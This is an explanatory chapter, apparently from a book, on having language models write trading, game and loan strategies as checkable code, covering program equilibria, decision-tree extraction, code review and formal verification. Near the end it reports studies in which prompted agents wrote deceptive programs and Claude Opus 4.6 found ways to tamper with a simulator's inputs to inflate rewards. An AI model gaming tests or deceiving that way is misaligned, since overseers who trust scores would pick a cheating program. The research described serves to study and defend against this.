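Trading limits can be expensive when they stop a legitimate order. If the volume feed failed and reported zero, the share-sale gate would refuse every order. With 5,800 shares unsold, each one-dollar fall in the price would cost the client $5,800. The firm could prepare for this by adding a second data feed or letting someone on the risk staff enter the volume by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which also has an LLM translate instructions into Cedar rules, reports from field tests that overly narrow rules can lead developers to switch off the protections entirely.

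## Having the language model write the strategy as code

A gate limits what an LLM agent can do, but the model still makes every decision while the agent runs. A firm can instead use the model's judgment before deployment. The model writes a program, and people and tools check it. Only the program runs, so the deployed policy is explicit even though a language model wrote it.

### Strategies written before play

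In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a complete strategy in prose for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into a Python function. In each round of the game, two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Earlier experiments had mostly asked an LLM for one move at a time, and models playing that way could miss a pattern as simple as an opponent copying their moves.

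The researchers requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. The first described the game plainly, the second also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. They generated 25 strategies for each combination, 450 programs in total. They checked the programs by hand before running them, fixing a bug if the intended behaviour was clear and replacing the strategy if it wasn't.

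They then played the programs against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds to see whether they behaved as requested. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated with each other in nearly every round, while its aggressive programs cooperated with the cooperative ones only 26% of the time. Against 11 well-known strategies written by people, the cooperative and neutral programs did well and the aggressive ones did badly.

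The tournaments also exposed a weakness. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. This table shows the average points per round when two cooperative programs met:

| Model and prompt | No accidents | 10% accidents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, plain | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, disguised | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disguised | 2.64 | 2.51 |

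Accidents alone would lower the average score of two players who always try to cooperate by only about 0.1 points a round. But many of the programs roughly followed tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After one accidental defection, two such programs take turns defecting and average 2.5 points, and another accident can leave them both defecting. Over a long match they would average 2.25. Anyone who reads the rule can work this out before the program plays.

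A program's success also depends on the other players. Willis and colleagues simulated groups of 12 players in which copies of successful players gradually replaced others until everyone had the same attitude. With the plain prompt and equal numbers of each attitude at the start, ChatGPT-4o's groups became entirely aggressive in 14% of runs and Claude's in 4%, compared with 33% if success had been random. When eight of the 12 players started aggressive, the figures rose to 66% and 36%. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but a firm could run the same tournament on programs from any model.

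### Code that other players can read

In those tournaments, the programs saw only each other's moves. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, asked what happens when programs can also read each other's code. Suppose two players meet for a single round and each submits this program:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:  cooperate
else:                                              defect
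```

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. In the ordinary one-round game, a promise to cooperate isn't credible, because each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Here each player's program will carry out the promise, and the other program can check its code before acting.

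Tennenholtz proved that a similar program can sustain many other outcomes in games with any number of players, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could get if all the others tried to hold that player's payoff down.

Such commitments can harm outsiders. In the pricing market from the section on pricing agents, two sellers could each submit a program that charges the monopoly price of $1.92 if the rival's program is identical and $1.47 otherwise. Each would earn $34 per period. A seller who switched to another program would face a rival charging $1.47 and earn at most $22, so both would keep charging $1.92. An antitrust official could at least read the agreement in the code, which is impossible with an LLM's weights.

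Comparing texts is brittle, since one extra space would end the cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a program that cooperates if it can find a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof if the maximum is large enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. The program also cooperates with one that always cooperates, although their texts differ. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

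Proofs about arbitrary opponents are much harder. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored that code and played randomly.

LLMs can often predict what a strategy will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. That is impressive for reading alone, but running the programs gives the right answer, and the researchers scored the models against those results.

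Readable code can also be written to mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had LLM agents play ten rounds of a contest in which they could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Agents told to use deception sometimes submitted programs that seemed designed mainly to fool the opponent, according to another LLM that labelled the strategies.

In Glass, players write their strategies in prose instead of code, and an LLM reads both texts and decides whether one player shares money with the other. Nine strategies require 81 such decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. An LLM can still recognise a reworded strategy as cooperative, which is an advantage over comparing texts. But a player can't be sure how an LLM will decide a borderline case, whereas a program's decision follows from its code.

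A commitment is also credible only if the code that runs is the code that others have read. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, at least when players don't choose programs at random. An operator who publishes only an LLM agent's prompt has this problem, because switching the model could change the agent's behaviour without changing the prompt.

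### Extracting a decision tree from a network

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) turned trained networks into readable policies in the form of decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball is moving left, and each path through the questions ends in an action.

Their method, VIPER, uses the network as a teacher:

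1. The network plays the game, and the software records each situation and the network's action.
2. The software trains a tree to predict those actions.
3. The tree plays, and the software records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached.
4. The software adds these examples to the old ones and trains a new tree. After many repetitions, it keeps the best tree.

The third step matters because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes (questions and final actions), while a similar method without the weighting needed 7,967.

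Bastani and colleagues proved their strongest result for a simplified Pong, in which a player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. The tree had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3, which Imandra also uses, found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The researchers added one question to the tree to fix this. Assuming a frictionless ball with a minimum vertical speed, Z3 then proved in less than five seconds that a ball starting in the upper half always returns safely within a fixed number of steps. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the player never loses.

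The original network did not make that mistake, but nobody could tell whether it made others. A proof about the tree therefore does not apply to the network, so a firm that wants the guarantee has to run the tree.

Extraction can also lose some performance. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

Later work has extended the method, but size remains a problem. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts it to multiple agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can't follow the computations of deep trees, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. The trees in *Formal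 Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 to 4,200 questions per agent, which is too many for a compliance officer to follow, though a verifier may be able to handle them.

Those trees read 50 numbers, whereas an LLM agent may read thousands of words. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which extracted a small tree without any loss of task success, suggests dividing the work in complex systems such as cars. A network would interpret the camera images, and a tree would choose the path. A firm could similarly have an LLM read the text and a program make the decision.

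### Which evidence returns

Suppose the investor from the first section asks an LLM to improve the share-selling program. The model suggests selling more slowly whenever the price is below the day's average so far:

```
if best_bid >= average_bid_today:
    cap = last_minute_volume // 10
else:
    cap = last_minute_volume // 20
```

The proof about total sales doesn't depend on the cap, so it still holds. A reader can also see that neither branch breaks the client's 10% limit. The model's reason for the change doesn't affect either conclusion. Any comment the model adds to explain the change may be wrong, but the code still determines the order.

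Having the LLM write the strategy as code fully restores replay, one of the five kinds of evidence. The firm may not be able to make the LLM write the same program twice, but replay only requires rerunning the existing program. The firm can also keep using the program after the supplier retires the model.

If the program is simple enough, the firm can again prove things about the strategy and review it by reading the code. Comparing versions of the program works well if the model makes small edits, as it did here. If it rewrites the whole program each time, a file comparison will show changes almost everywhere, and the firm will learn more by running both versions on the same days.

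Having the model write the strategy as code restores only some of a backtest's reliability, because its rules can reflect past prices in its training data. The use of the day's average may be an example, so the firm still needs to test the program on prices from after the training data ends.

### What judgment adds

Code might be expected to play worse than the model that wrote it, but in simple games it often plays better. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs for 16 one-player games and improve them using the results, about 89 times per game on average. They compared the programs with larger models that chose every move themselves:

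| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Program by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |

The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 at two levels of reasoning cost about $640. The programs' higher average slightly overstates their advantage, because GPT-5.2 with high effort won five of the 16 games, the programs won three, and they tied in the rest. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by an LLM outscored an LLM that chose each action on all six Atari games tested. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports a 29–1 result in Connect Four for a slightly different method, in which the LLM coded the rules and a standard search program used them to choose moves.

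These games have fixed rules and quick, clear scores, so a model can try a program, see what went wrong and improve it. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games played in free text, such as the party game Mafia. They also did not try to write complete policies for two-player games, which they consider much harder.

A loan file has more in common with the excluded games. Suppose an applicant missed three payments last year, and a letter in the file explains that she was in hospital and has since paid everything back. A program that rejects anyone with three missed payments would turn her down. A programmer could add an exception for illness, but the next file might involve a bank error, a divorce or a letter that looks forged. Code assigns an action to every situation, as Osborne's definition requires, but the action may be foolish in situations the programmer never imagined. An LLM can weigh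 facts that nobody listed in advance.

Trading has such cases too. If a false report of fraud pushed the share price down from $52 to $49.62, the share-selling program would keep selling. An agent that read the company's denial could wait. If 5,800 shares were left and the price returned to $52, waiting would earn the client about $13,800 more. But a false denial could also mislead the agent, because it acts on what it reads.

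A bank could try to keep both advantages by having an LLM fill in a form from the loan file, with fields for income, missed payments and the reason for them. A program would then use the form to make the decision. An employee could check each field against the documents, and the bank could replay the decision and prove that the rule has certain properties. But the decision would leave out any fact that had no field on the form, and if the LLM entered a wrong number, the program would still apply the rule to it. This works best when the bank can list in advance nearly everything that should affect the decision.

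### More code than people can review

Models can write programs faster than people can read them. At ten minutes each, checking the 450 programs from Willis and colleagues before running them would have taken 75 hours. A firm under pressure may skip this work. At Knight Capital, code that nobody had retested caused large losses in live trading.

People may review AI-written code less critically than they should. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review. On one measure of redundancy, changes by AI agents scored nearly twice as high as changes by people, because the agents tended to write new code instead of reusing existing code. Yet reviewers' comments on the agents' changes were more often neutral or positive. The paper suggests that reviewers relax when code looks correct and passes its tests. The comments are only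 indirect evidence of this, since a reviewer can be both friendly and thorough. But the redundancy is itself a risk, because if a trading program calculates the volume cap in two places, someone may later correct one and miss the other.

Other LLMs can help review the code, but results so far are mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 22,000 AI-written review comments, which found that comments proposing specific code were more likely to lead to changes. Other studies it cites found that AI reviewers can save people effort but may also add comments without speeding up reviews.

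Automatic tests catch many ordinary bugs, but a program can exploit a weak test. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had models write policies for simulated groups that must share resources. Software rejected programs that tried to use files or the network, then ran the rest for 50 steps to catch crashes. Gallego found no cheating in the main experiments. But when he prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the system, it found five ways to alter the simulated world its program received as input. Some raised the reward up to 59-fold and also improved the measures of fairness and sustainability, so a firm that looked only at the scores would have picked one of these programs.

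Machine-checked proofs could reduce how much people have to read. *AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into a specification of what it must do, the code that does it, and the material that helps a prover confirm that the two match. If the prover accepts the proof, a reviewer can concentrate on the specification. For the share sale, the limit on total sales might take only one line of specification, even if the code is 500 lines long.

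Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) did no formal verification and called it an open question whether LLM-written code could be proved safe with machine-checkable proofs. The verified customer-service plans in the previous section show that it can in small cases, but those plans had no loops, and a trading program has at least one. Researchers are now testing models on harder tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes some benchmarks where the model only fills in the missing parts of a proof and others where it writes both the program and its proof.

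A proof is only as useful as its specification. *AlgoVeri* gives the example of a program that searches a list for a value. If the specification requires only that any position the program returns must contain the value, a program that always answers "not found" would pass. The limit on total sales has the same gap, because a program that never sells a share satisfies it. The reviewer would have to add a requirement that the program sell all 10,000 shares by the end of the day if the price stays above $49.50 and enough shares trade. If a model drafts the specification, a person still has to compare it with the client's order, as with VeriGuard's conditions.
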